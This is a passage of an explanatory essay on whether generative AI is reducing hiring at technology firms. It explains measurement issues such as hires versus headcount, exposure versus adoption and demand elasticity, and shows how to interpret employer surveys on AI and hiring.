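# Is AI Changing Hiring at Technology Firms? How to Read the Evidence

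## What counts as a change in hiring, and how AI could cause one

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images or computer code from written instructions. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and programmers were among the first skilled workers to use it heavily. Technology firms, meaning companies whose main business is software, computing or internet services, sell these tools and also employ many of the people whose work the tools can partly do. Over the same few years, hiring at these firms went from boom to slump. People disagree about how much of the slump is due to AI, partly because they are counting different things.

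AI reduced hiring at a firm if the firm hired fewer people than it would have without AI. An earlier year's hiring is a poor guide to that second number. Suppose a firm hired 200 engineers in 2022 and 140 in 2024. If a weaker market alone would have cut hiring to 150, AI accounts for 10 of the 60 fewer hires. If the market alone would have cut it to 120, AI added 20 hires even though total hiring fell. Nobody can observe how many people the firm would have hired without AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of firms that bought an AI coding assistant, therefore has to estimate the hires a firm would have made "had it not adopted" the tool.

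"Without AI" can mean either that one firm had not adopted AI while other firms still did, or that no firm had. A software company that avoids AI may still lose customers to a rival that uses it, and so hire less. Raymond and Dillon note that adopting firms may grow at their competitors' expense, so an effect measured at adopters may differ from the effect on the whole market.

### Hires, headcount and job postings

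Hires are the people who join a company during a period, and headcount is the number on its payroll at a given date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* for its monthly US survey of job openings and labour turnover defines hires as all additions to the payroll during the month, and employment as everyone on the payroll for the pay period that includes the 12th. The net change in employment is hires minus separations (people leaving), according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. The survey counts contractors and agency staff under the company that formally employs them. A software firm that lets 200 contractors go because AI now does their work would therefore not report them as separations.

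The number of hires can change a lot while headcount barely changes. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 engineers loses 1.2 percent of them each month, so it hires 12 a month to stay the same size. If it cuts hiring by a quarter, to nine a month, and the leaving rate does not change, headcount falls by three engineers, or 0.3 percent, in the first month.

| Time since the cut | Hires per month | Engineers on the payroll | Monthly hires as a share of headcount |
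|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 1,000 | 1.20% |
| 1 year | 9 | 966 | 0.93% |
| 2 years | 9 | 937 | 0.96% |
| 5 years | 9 | 871 | 1.03% |
| Eventually | 9 | 750 | 1.20% |

In the first year the firm hires 108 engineers instead of 144, which anyone looking for a job there will notice. Its headcount falls by 3.4 percent, which an outsider could easily attribute to a slow quarter. If engineers also become reluctant to quit while jobs are scarce, headcount falls even more slowly. The proportions are the same at real firms. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so they calculate that a 7.6 percent cut in hiring would lower technical headcount by only about 2 percent after a year. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In their simple before-and-after comparison, adopters' technical hiring fell 10.1 percent relative to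 non-adopters', while their technical headcount rose 6.7 percent, because adopters had recruited heavily in 2021 and kept the people.

The hiring rate can also mislead, as the table's last column shows. It returns to its old level while the firm still hires no more than nine people a month, because the workforce has shrunk. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in US administrative records on workers aged 22 to 24. Their hires fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but their hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, which Tucker attributes to the smaller employment base.

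Job postings are an even less direct measure of hiring. A posting is an advertised vacancy, and it may lead to one hire, several or none. The official US survey instead counts job openings, which it defines more strictly. An opening must be a specific position with work available that could start within 30 days, and the employer must be actively recruiting outsiders for it. Recruiting by word of mouth qualifies, though a database of online advertisements would miss it. If a graduate accepts an offer in October for a job that begins in July, the survey counts neither an opening nor a hire in the months between.

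Job openings can fall without any change in hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts openings on the last business day of the month, but counts hires over the whole month. The number of openings therefore depends on how long positions stay open as well as how many positions firms open. A firm that opens ten positions a month and takes two months to fill each one has about 20 open at any time. If it learns to fill them in one month, it has about ten open but still hires ten people a month.

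### Who uses AI, and where technical workers work

AI adoption is a firm's purchase or regular use of AI tools. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, or is used for, whether or not a given employer uses it. A programmer at a bank that forbids AI tools therefore has the same exposure score as a programmer at a start-up that uses them heavily. A high score does not imply fewer jobs. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) relies on an index that Felten, Raj and Seamans built in 2021 from the overlap between the abilities an occupation requires and what AI can do, and it states that the index does not show whether AI replaces labour or complements it.

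Exposure predicts the use of generative AI at work, but imperfectly. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of European workers, reports that exposure strongly predicted who used it, though some people in even the least exposed occupations did too. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of workers which tasks they used it for. Exposure scores explained only part of the pattern in their answers.

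Adoption is hard to define because a firm and its staff can adopt AI separately. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it, and workers not using it at firms that had. In their US survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The share reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Those sectors have many exposed occupations, but even there a comparison based on exposure treats many non-adopters as adopters.

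Technology firms and technical occupations overlap only partly. A technical worker builds, tests, deploys, secures or supports software, in any industry. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers held about 1.7 million US jobs in 2025. Of these, 29 percent were in computer systems design and related services, 11 percent in finance and insurance, 10 percent at software publishers and 8 percent in manufacturing. Some of the other developers work at internet companies that the statistics classify under other industries, but a large share of American developers do not work for technology firms.

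Counting by industry includes different workers than counting by occupation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) places about 5.6 percent of US workers in high-tech industries, a figure that includes those industries' accountants and recruiters, and some manufacturing. A bank that stops hiring developers therefore changes only the occupational figures, while an internet company that stops hiring recruiters changes only the technology-firm figures. Raymond and Dillon's study of technical hiring covers eight technical roles, from software engineers to cybersecurity and design engineers, but only a quarter of its firms are in information technology.

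Most researchers measure headcount or postings in occupations exposed to AI, across all industries. Exposure scores are public and cover all workers, whereas only a firm and its suppliers have records of which tools it bought. The best-known example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), tracks payroll employment by occupation and describes its results as early indicators rather than causal estimates. This evidence bears on hiring at technology firms that have adopted AI, but applying it there means assuming that headcount or postings track hires, that exposure tracks adoption, and that technology firms follow the same pattern as other industries.

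### Three channels from AI to staffing

Raymond and Dillon distinguish three ways an AI tool can change how many people a firm needs. It can reduce the labour each task takes, make software cheaper so that the firm builds more of it, and move tasks between roles, for instance from junior to senior engineers. They calculate the staff needed in a given role as the total number of software tasks, multiplied by the share that goes to that role, divided by the number of tasks one person in the role completes.

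A hypothetical department shows how these effects interact. It completes 1,000 tasks a year, split equally between juniors and seniors, and each engineer finishes ten, so it employs 50 of each. If AI lets everyone finish 12.5 tasks and the workload stays the same, the department needs 40 of each. But software is now cheaper to produce, and if the firm responds by taking on 1,250 tasks, the department needs 50 of each again. If seniors also use AI to do some work they used to delegate, and the juniors' share of tasks drops from 50 to 40 percent, the department needs 40 juniors and 60 seniors. Total headcount is still 100, but there are a fifth fewer junior positions than at the start.

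Staff numbers show only the combined effect of all three channels. Comparing juniors and seniors in the same role at the same firm partly separates them, because the growth in total work is common to both groups and cancels out, leaving differences in productivity and in who does what. AI can also lower productivity, since engineers who spend their time checking and repairing AI-written code may finish fewer tasks than before. Managers hire for next year's work, so if they expect AI to save labour, they may hold back now, before it has saved any. That still counts as a change in hiring that AI caused.

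A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract the tasks from about 9.4 million US job postings and judge which of them AI could greatly speed up. The share of such tasks rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the paper attributes 52 percent of the decline to employers advertising fewer of the kinds of job exposed to AI, and about 39 percent to changes in the tasks listed for the same kinds of job. However, employers can rewrite an advertisement without changing the work itself.

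### Whether cheaper software means more jobs or fewer

The outcome of the contest between saving labour and building more depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, gives a simple model of it. Let A be productivity, the output per worker, and L the number of workers, so that output is A × L. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on their savings, the price of a unit is the wage divided by A. Customers then decide how much to buy at that price, and the firm employs as many people as it takes to make it. Write e for the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With e constant, it follows that

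L varies as A^(e−1).

If A rises by 25 percent, the price falls by 20 percent. If e is 0.5, customers buy about 12 percent more, which is less than the extra output the existing staff can produce, so employment falls by about 11 percent. If e is 1.5, customers buy about 40 percent more and employment rises by about 12 percent. If e is exactly 1, employment doesn't change, as in the invented department above. A tool that raises each engineer's output by the same amount everywhere can therefore reduce employment in some markets and increase it in others.

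The formula's assumptions are strong, and relaxing them mostly makes job growth harder to get:

- *Savings passed on in prices.* If the firm keeps its prices where they were and takes the savings as profit, sales do not grow, and a 25 percent productivity gain means 20 percent fewer staff whatever e is.
- *Labour the only input.* Suppose salaries make up 60 percent of costs, with servers, licences and AI subscriptions making up the rest in fixed proportion to output. The price then falls by 12 percent instead of 20, and with e at 1.5 employment falls by about 3 percent where the simple formula gave a 12 percent rise. The break-even elasticity moves from 1 to about 1.75.
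- *Fixed wages.* If firms compete for a limited supply of engineers, some of the gain goes into higher pay, and employment grows less. If demand for engineers weakens, lower pay softens the fall.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds two complications. Firms can substitute machines for workers to varying degrees, and rising productivity makes households richer, which shifts demand from some goods to others. Bessen's A also stands for tools that make workers more productive, and does not cover AI that takes over a position entirely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI applicants compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment would rise under Bessen's formula, but in the simulation unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for more of the loss than layoffs did. At an elasticity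 of 4, unemployment rose by 0.7 points. Because these results come from a simulation, they show what could happen but not how likely it is.

History suggests that e changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, estimates that the elasticity of demand in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Early on, most people could not afford as much of these goods as they wanted, so each price cut brought in many new buyers. Once people had enough, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Bessen concludes that automation first raised employment in these industries and later reduced it.

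The main question is where software lies on that path, which cannot be inferred from cloth and steel. Much software is never sold. For a bank's internal systems, e measures how many more projects managers approve when each one costs less, and the backlogs in corporate IT departments suggest that e may be high. A single firm can also face more elastic demand than its industry does, because a price cut wins customers from rivals, so firms that adopt AI may add staff while the industry as a whole cuts jobs.

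### From code completion to agents

Productivity, the A in the formula, depends on the tools, which changed greatly while economists were collecting their data. GitHub Copilot, the assistant in Raymond and Dillon's study, went on sale to businesses in January 2023. It suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, and later added a chat window for questions about the code. On SWE-bench, a test of real problems from 12 open-source projects, the best models solved under 5 percent in 2023 and nearly 80 percent by early 2026. By then companies could buy agents, which plan a piece of work, edit the files, run the tests and try again with little supervision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an AI agent has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes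 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. The forum post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since the test has few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

METR's tasks have clearer instructions and a more definite test of success than most paid work, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, who lacks the background knowledge of an engineer already on the project. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can replace a day and a half of an experienced employee's work. Still, the agents of 2026 do a different kind of work from the assistants of 2023. Raymond and Dillon's hiring data and the job postings that Wang and colleagues analysed both end in June 2025, before Claude Code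 and Cursor, two of the main coding agents, launched their versions for large companies.

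## Reading employer surveys on AI and hiring

Employer surveys are more current than hiring records, because researchers can question managers in February and publish the answers by May. Surveys can also capture an estimate that no record contains, because a manager who says AI has reduced hiring has roughly estimated how many people the firm would have hired without it.

Employer surveys on AI and hiring give conflicting results. In early 2026, far more chief executives of large American companies expected AI to increase their hiring than expected it to cut jobs. Among Indian IT firms surveyed at about the same time, nearly three times as many had reduced hiring because of AI as had increased it. Comparing such results requires knowing who answered, whether they were reporting changes or predicting them, which staff they had in mind, and how the researchers calculated the headline number.

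### What a net balance measures

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, surveys employers of technical staff every year. The *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) gives AI a "net hiring effect" of +26 percent for 2025 and +31 percent for 2026. This is the percentage of respondents reporting an increase minus the percentage reporting a decrease, excluding those who did not know. The 2026 figure is the 44 percent who expected AI to increase their organisation's headcount minus the 13 percent who expected it to decrease headcount. The other 43 percent expected no difference.

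A figure of +31 percent is therefore a gap of 31 percentage points between two groups of respondents, not a 31 percent increase in hiring. It does not measure how many people anyone hired. Suppose 100 organisations employ 1,000 people each. If 44 of them add one person and 13 cut 50 people each, the balance is +31, yet total employment falls by 606, or 0.6 percent. Each answer also counts equally, whatever the employer's size, so a start-up with 30 staff can offset a company with 30,000.

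The name "net hiring effect" is also misleading because respondents answered a question about headcount, which can grow even while hiring falls. They answered in February 2026, so the +31 is mostly a forecast, while the +26 covers a year that had already ended.

The same subtraction works on other surveys. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked 203 Texas firms that use AI how it had affected their employment. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), 76.4 percent answered that AI had not affected their need for workers, and 4.4 percent that it had changed the type of workers they needed but not the number. Another 1.0 percent (about 2 firms) needed more workers, and 10.4 percent (about 21 firms) needed fewer. The balance is 1.0 minus 10.4, or about −9. Leaving out the "don't know" answers, as the Linux Foundation does, makes it −10.

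Researchers have to ask about the size of expected changes to turn a balance into an amount. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Firm Data on AI*, which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over the next three years, 63 percent expected AI to have no effect on their firm's employment, 18 percent expected it to cause a fall of less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expected a larger fall. The remaining 11 percent or so expected a rise, so the balance was about −15. To estimate an average, the researchers counted every small change as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent. The expected falls lower the average by 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5, or 1.05 percentage points. The expected rises offset about a third of a point, which brings the average to −0.7 percent.

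So in this survey a balance of −15 corresponds to an average cut of less than 1 percent. If the Linux Foundation's respondents were thinking of changes of similar size, their +31 would mean growth of 1 or 2 percent. This is only a rough guide, partly because the 7.5 percent is an assumption that treats a firm planning to cut a third of its staff the same as one planning to cut 6 percent.

The percentage effect on hires can be larger than the effect on headcount, but here it is still small. British executives expected AI to lower employment by 1.4 percent over three years, and those who expected a cut thought about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. For the hypothetical firm with 1,000 engineers that hires 12 a month, that would mean 14 fewer engineers after three years. About nine of those would come from lower hiring, a 2 percent drop from the 432 people it would otherwise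 have hired. But most firms in the survey expected no effect, so the average describes few of them.

Some researchers report the average answer on a scale instead. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers at 1,247 firms rated how AI would affect their hiring of entry-level staff over the next two years. The mean was 2.684, where 3 is neutral, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.645 to 2.723. This is clearly below neutral, but the unit is a step on the questionnaire's scale. If everyone who expected a change chose the step next to neutral, the mean would correspond to a balance of about −32. If some chose more extreme steps, the balance could be closer to zero. 63 percent of firms expected no effect. The mean for experienced staff was about 0.14 higher, still below neutral.

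### The surveys closest to technology firms

Only 52 percent of the Linux Foundation's 400 respondents worked for technology firms, meaning organisations that earn most of their revenue from IT products or services. All 400 respondents hire, recruit or train IT professionals. For 2025, the balance was +22 at IT-industry firms and +31 at companies in other industries that use IT to deliver their products.

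Organisation size made a bigger difference. The balance for 2025 was +28 at organisations with fewer than 250 employees, +29 at those with 250 to 4,999 and +42 at those with 5,000 to 19,999. It was −4 at organisations with 20,000 or more, where 24 percent reported that AI had increased headcount and 28 percent that it had reduced it. Gerosa and colleagues suggest that smaller employers may be hiring people the largest ones let go, though the survey did not track workers from one employer to another.

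The −4 is also based on few answers. About 128 respondents worked for organisations with at least 5,000 employees, and only some of those organisations had 20,000 or more. Even if all 128 had belonged to the largest group, random sampling error alone would be about 12 points either way. The figure is therefore compatible with no effect or a modest positive one, although chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between −4 and +42. The result for the largest organisations matters for total hiring because one of them can employ more engineers than hundreds of start-ups.

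LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for software engineering managers, surveyed 883 members of its community in June 2025. Its *AI Impact Report 2025* (2025) has two results on junior engineers that seem to contradict each other. Of the respondents, 24 percent expected their company to have more junior engineers over the next 12 months and 18 percent expected fewer, a balance of +6 percentage points, compared with +24 for senior engineers. Yet 54 percent also expected companies to hire fewer juniors because of AI.

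The two questions differ in subject and format. One asked about headcount at the respondent's own company over the next 12 months and did not mention AI. A manager who expected sales to recover could answer "increase" while believing that AI was holding back junior hiring. The other question asked how the adoption of AI coding tools would affect junior engineers, without specifying a company or a date. Respondents could tick any number of effects from a list that included "fewer junior engineers will be hired" but had no option for more. There is therefore no opposing share to subtract from the 54 percent. Respondents who thought AI would increase junior hiring could only leave the box empty, as did those who had no view.

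A third question in the same survey was about changes AI had already caused. Forty-eight percent of respondents reported that adopting AI had significantly changed their team structures in the past year. Of those, 26 percent reported consolidated or reduced headcount, and 10 percent reported a significant increase. That is about 12 percent and 5 percent of the whole sample, or a balance of roughly −8. These answer options were also lopsided, because respondents could report a reduction of any size but only a "significant" increase.

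In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), 62 percent of respondents expected companies to hire fewer junior engineers, up from 54 percent. The rise suggests that engineering managers have become more pessimistic, but it doesn't show that companies hired fewer junior engineers. Reports of what companies had done were steadier. In LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey of 600 engineering leaders, 35 percent reported a hiring freeze at their company in the previous 12 months, the same share as in 2025 and down from 50 percent in 2024. In that survey, 84 percent believed that AI would make it harder for junior developers to enter the profession and advance in it. The survey also found that 62 percent listed the effect on junior developers among their biggest concerns about AI coding tools, a figure easily confused with the 62 percent in *The AI Impact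 Report*.

The most negative answers come from India. For *AI and Jobs: This Time Is No Different*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) at the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, a think tank in Delhi, collected 651 responses from people at 620 IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked whether AI had changed the number of workers the organisation was hiring. 65 percent said hiring had decreased, 24 percent said it had increased and 11 percent reported no major change, which gives a balance of −41.

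Their summary describes this as "a moderation in overall hiring", and elsewhere they call it modest. The hiring question did not measure how much hiring had changed, so it cannot support the word "modest". A separate question about team sizes in the divisions that AI affected most provides some support. Its average answers ranged from −0.15 to −0.70, on a scale where −1 means a modest decrease. Rediff's *AI adoption leading to moderation in entry-level hiring* (2026) repeated the phrase "modest moderation" and left out the 65 percent, but included the researchers' caution that the slowdown fits the IT industry's wider post-pandemic trend and cannot be attributed to AI alone.

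The Indian firms' other answers were less negative. Over the previous 24 months, 55 percent had reduced entry-level employment and 35 percent had increased it, for a balance of −20. The balance for mid-level employment was +17, and 82 percent of firms reported no change among senior staff. The question about these past changes did not mention AI. When asked how AI would affect the size of their workforce over the next two years, 28 percent expected an increase and 27 percent a decrease.

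### Benchmarks from other industries

Executives outside the technology industry mostly report that AI has had no effect on employment so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90 percent reported no effect at their firm over the past three years. The average effect was −0.14 percent in Britain, −0.09 percent in the United States, +0.07 percent in Germany and +0.32 percent in Australia. The executives' forecasts were more negative, as were those of firms in Texas. Among Texas firms already using AI, 4.0 percent told the Dallas Fed that they expected AI to increase their need for workers over the next few years, and 29.3 percent expected it to reduce that need. The first share minus the second is about −25 percentage points, compared with −9 for AI's effect so far.

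Expectations also differ by company size. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest workforce gains. Yotzov and colleagues likewise found that larger British firms expected bigger cuts.

A survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) does not fit this pattern. KPMG questioned 100 chief executives of American companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a direct result of AI, 55 percent expected to increase hiring over the next year, 36 percent expected no net change in their workforce and 9 percent expected reductions. These answers do not exclude one another, so the difference of +46 between the first and last figures does not measure the expected net change in jobs. A company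 can recruit machine-learning engineers, cut its customer-support staff and finish the year with as many employees as before.

In KPMG's global survey of chief executives the previous summer, 35 percent were planning AI-related reductions "in some areas" over the next two to five years, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). ESG News' *Global CEOs Cut Economic Optimism, Boost AI and Hiring Plans* (2025) reported that 92 percent in the same survey expected to expand headcount. These answers seem far apart, and a headline could use either one, but both can be true because a company can cut jobs in some areas while adding staff overall.

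Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, asked 110 heads of human resources about entry-level jobs in late 2025. At 22 percent of organisations, "at least one business leader" had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. This does not mean that 22 percent of organisations had ended entry-level hiring. If each leader had a 2 percent chance of having stopped, a company with 12 leaders would have about a 22 percent chance of having at least one who had. The wording also makes large organisations more likely to answer yes, because they have more leaders.

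### Why the signs differ

| Survey | Question | More (%) | Fewer (%) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerosa and colleagues | AI's effect on headcount, 2025 | 39 | 14 | +26 |
| Gerosa and colleagues | AI's effect on headcount, 2026 | 44 | 13 | +31 |
| LeadDev, 2025 | Number of junior engineers, next 12 months (AI not mentioned) | 24 | 18 | +6 |
| Mishra and colleagues | AI's effect on hiring so far | 24 | 65 | −41 |
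| Mishra and colleagues | AI's effect on workforce size, next two years | 28 | 27 | +1 |
| Dallas Fed | AI's effect on need for workers so far | 1.0 | 10.4 | −9 |
| Dallas Fed | AI's effect on need for workers, next few years | 4.0 | 29.3 | −25 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | AI's effect on employment, next three years | 11 | 26 | −15 |
| KPMG | Hiring or job cuts due to AI, next year | 55 | 9 | +46 |

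(The +26 comes from unrounded shares.)

Sector cannot be the main explanation. The Linux Foundation's IT-industry respondents gave a balance of +22 for 2025 and the Indian IT firms gave −41, a difference of 63 points between two samples from broadly the same industry. Part of the gap may arise because much of India's IT industry carries out standardised tasks for clients, the kind of work Mishra and colleagues expected AI to speed up most. But the two surveys also asked different questions and chose their respondents differently.

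The Indian question was about hiring, which usually changes before headcount does. The Dallas question was about the "need for workers", which is vaguer than hiring or headcount. One Texas wholesaler commented that AI would probably not change current staffing but "might delay adding workers". Such a delay reduces future hiring, but an executive in the same position could reasonably tick "has not impacted our need for workers". Question order may also matter. Before the hiring question, the Indian respondents had named the business functions AI affected most and rated the exposure of 14 occupations, which may have made them more likely to attribute to AI a change that had several causes. Only 11 percent of them chose "no major change", while more than 90 percent of respondents in the four-country survey reported no effect.

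The way a survey scores answers can skew its results even when the question is balanced. Mishra and colleagues report that demand has risen most for the occupations with the highest AI exposure, including software developers. They scored "increased a lot" as 1.5, "increased a little" as 0.5, "stayed the same" as 0 and "decreased" as −1. If 40 percent of firms chose "increased a lot", 40 percent chose "decreased" and the rest chose "stayed the same", the occupation would score +0.2 even though the first two groups are the same size. The ranking of occupations may still hold, but a score slightly above zero is weak evidence that demand grew.

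How researchers recruit respondents can also affect the results. The Linux Foundation advertised its survey to its own subscribers and members, to partner communities and on social media, and also paid a panel company to supply respondents. Only 3 percent of the organisations had no plans to use AI, and Gerosa and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent those actively investing in it. Organisations building AI products need staff for that work. The Indian team approached about 6,500 people and got answers from a tenth of them, who may have had stronger views on AI than the rest.

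Yotzov and colleagues drew on standing panels in each country, three of them run by central banks. In the American and British panels, staff confirm each executive's position by telephone and do not pay for answers. The researchers cite evidence that up to 80 percent of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups can be impostors. They also show that their panels' forecasts of sales and employment have tracked what later happened. This suggests that the executives understand their own firms' prospects, but it does not show whether they can tell how much of a change is due to AI.

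Demand for AI specialists raises the Linux Foundation's overall result. When respondents were asked about each type of role separately, the balance for 2025 was +60 for AI-specific jobs, +28 for software development, +16 for testing and +8 for entry-level technical jobs. If a company hires five machine-learning engineers because of AI and leaves three junior positions unfilled, its answer to a question about overall headcount will be an increase. A graduate looking for a first programming job would learn more from the +8, which comes from 29 percent reporting more entry-level jobs and 22 percent fewer. Still, specialists cannot account for the whole positive result, since the balance for software development is also clearly positive.

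Most of the organisations that paid for these surveys sell products or services related to the survey topics. The Linux Foundation sells training and certifications. The head of its education business wrote the foreword to its report, which is subtitled "Not a jobs crisis, but a skills crisis with an upskilling answer" and advises job seekers to pursue certifications. KPMG and Gartner sell advice on adopting AI and managing staff. LeadDev's partner for its 2025 report was DX, which helps companies measure developer productivity. One of that report's main findings was that companies lack ways to measure AI's effects.

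A sponsor's interest is still a poor predictor of the numbers. OpenAI supported the Indian study and helped conceive it, and would presumably prefer to hear that AI does not destroy jobs, yet that study has the most negative balance in the table. If OpenAI did influence the study, this is more likely to show in the title and the word "modest" than in the answers. Readers can guard against such influence by finding the full table of responses and redoing the subtraction.

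Asking the same question repeatedly removes some of these problems, because a constant bias cannot cause a change in the answers. The Linux Foundation's 2025 survey forecast a balance of +21 for that year, and the 2026 survey reported +26. But the 2026 survey recruited new respondents, 400 compared with 556 in 2025, so the difference may come from who answered. The British panel used by Yotzov and colleagues provides a better comparison. Between February and April 2025, its executives expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by 0.8 percent over the following three years. By the winter of 2025–26, executives answering the same question expected a reduction of 1.4 percent.

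## Why many employers say it is too early to tell

A net balance counts only the respondents who reported an increase or a decrease, so it leaves out those who did not know. In some surveys, that group is large. For its *Engineering Leadership Report 2025*, LeadDev asked 617 engineers and engineering managers in March 2025 how generative AI had affected, or would affect, their organisation's headcount. Of these, 54 percent expected no impact that year, 9 percent expected a reduction and 4 percent an increase, while 35 percent were not sure or did not know.

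ShiftMag's article about the survey, *No engineering productivity gains, and no jobs lost due to AI*, reported the 54 percent but not the 35 percent. The survey supports neither half of that title, since 3 percent of respondents said that AI had already reduced their headcount in 2024, and 68 percent reported at least a slight gain in productivity.

Leaving out the unsure respondents makes the result look firmer. Of those who gave a definite answer about 2025, 81 percent (54 out of 67) expected no impact, compared with just over half of the full sample. Applying the higher figure to everyone means assuming that the unsure respondents' organisations would turn out like the rest. The share of organisations that cut staff because of AI would have been 9 percent if none of the unsure respondents' organisations had done so, and 44 percent if all of them had.

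The same arithmetic applies to any survey. Dropping the unsure answers divides every other share by 1 − d, where d is the share of unsure answers, so a balance moves further from zero but keeps its sign. Gerosa and colleagues drop the unsure answers from the Linux Foundation's charts. If 35 percent of their respondents had been unsure, a balance of +31 among the others would be +20 for the whole sample.

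The share of unsure answers varies a lot with the question. The table adds figures from the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and from the May 2026 survey of Texas firms in the Dallas Fed's *Texas Business Outlook Surveys* (2026).

| Survey and question | Fewer (%) | No change (%) | More (%) | Don't know (%) | "No change" if "don't know" is dropped (%) |
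|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeadDev, March 2025: AI's effect on headcount in 2025 | 9 | 54 | 4 | 35 | 81 |
| LeadDev, June 2025: number of employees, next 12 months (AI not mentioned) | 12 | 45 | 37 | 5 | 48 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026: AI's effect on number of employees, past year | 14 | 66 | 8 | 13 | 75 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026: AI's effect on number of employees, next year | 39 | 43 | 10 | 8 | 47 |
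| Dallas Fed, May 2026: AI's effect on need for workers so far | 10 | 81 | 1 | 8 | 88 |

(For Texas, "no change" includes firms that needed different workers but the same number.)

### What an unsure answer can mean

A manager who says it is too early to tell may mean that AI has had no effect yet, that it has had an effect nobody has measured, or that the firm has not decided how to respond. If nobody has measured the effect, hiring may already have risen or fallen. A firm that has not decided may leave vacancies empty until it does, which itself reduces hiring.

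McKinsey's respondents were more often unsure about AI's effect over the past year (13 percent) than over the next (8 percent). Indecision cannot explain a "don't know" about a year that has already ended, so these answers suggest that a common reason for uncertainty is that firms have not measured the effect.

LeadDev's two surveys also suggest that most respondents had a view of where headcount was going, but many could not say how much AI had to do with it. In June, only 5 percent were unsure how their company's workforce would change, whereas in March, 35 percent were unsure about AI's effect on headcount. Both samples included many people who do not manage staff, about 35 percent in March and 40 percent in June, so ignorance of staffing plans is unlikely to explain the gap.

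In October 2025, the engineering newsletter Refactoring published a survey of 435 readers, partly funded by Augment Code, which makes AI coding tools. About 29 percent reported that AI had changed their hiring, in most cases by slowing it. Refactoring called these numbers inconclusive. It judged that many firms had slowed hiring because they no longer knew which roles, skills and levels of seniority they would need, not because they had worked out that fewer people could do the work. Such a firm could honestly say it is too early to tell while already hiring fewer people because of AI.

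### Shallow use

AI can have little effect on hiring at a firm that barely uses it. Of the 163 Texas service firms in the Dallas Fed survey that used AI, 25.2 percent were only testing it, 52.1 percent had a small share of employees using it regularly, and 22.7 percent had many regular users. When manufacturers are included, 43 of the 203 firms using AI had many regular users, and about 27 of those, or 13 percent of the 203, had built AI into their core processes. Many of the firms that reported no impact on their need for workers were therefore using AI too lightly for it to have had much effect.

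Shallow use is a weaker explanation for software teams. In June 2025, 31 percent of LeadDev's respondents said AI tools were widely adopted in their engineering organisation. In another LeadDev survey, of 600 respondents in April 2026, 54 percent said coding tools and agents were widely or totally adopted, as did 70 percent of the 591 engineering leaders surveyed for LeadDev's 2026 report on AI's impact. Yet only 8 percent of the April respondents said AI had reduced their headcount in 2025.

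LeadDev also asked its April respondents for the main way AI was affecting their approach to engineering talent. Only 12 percent chose "AI has not significantly changed our talent strategy yet". Another 49 percent were mainly training existing engineers to use AI, and 18 percent were mainly expecting more output from their teams. Expecting more from the same team can reduce later hiring even if no one decides to hire less.

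### Few firms measure the results

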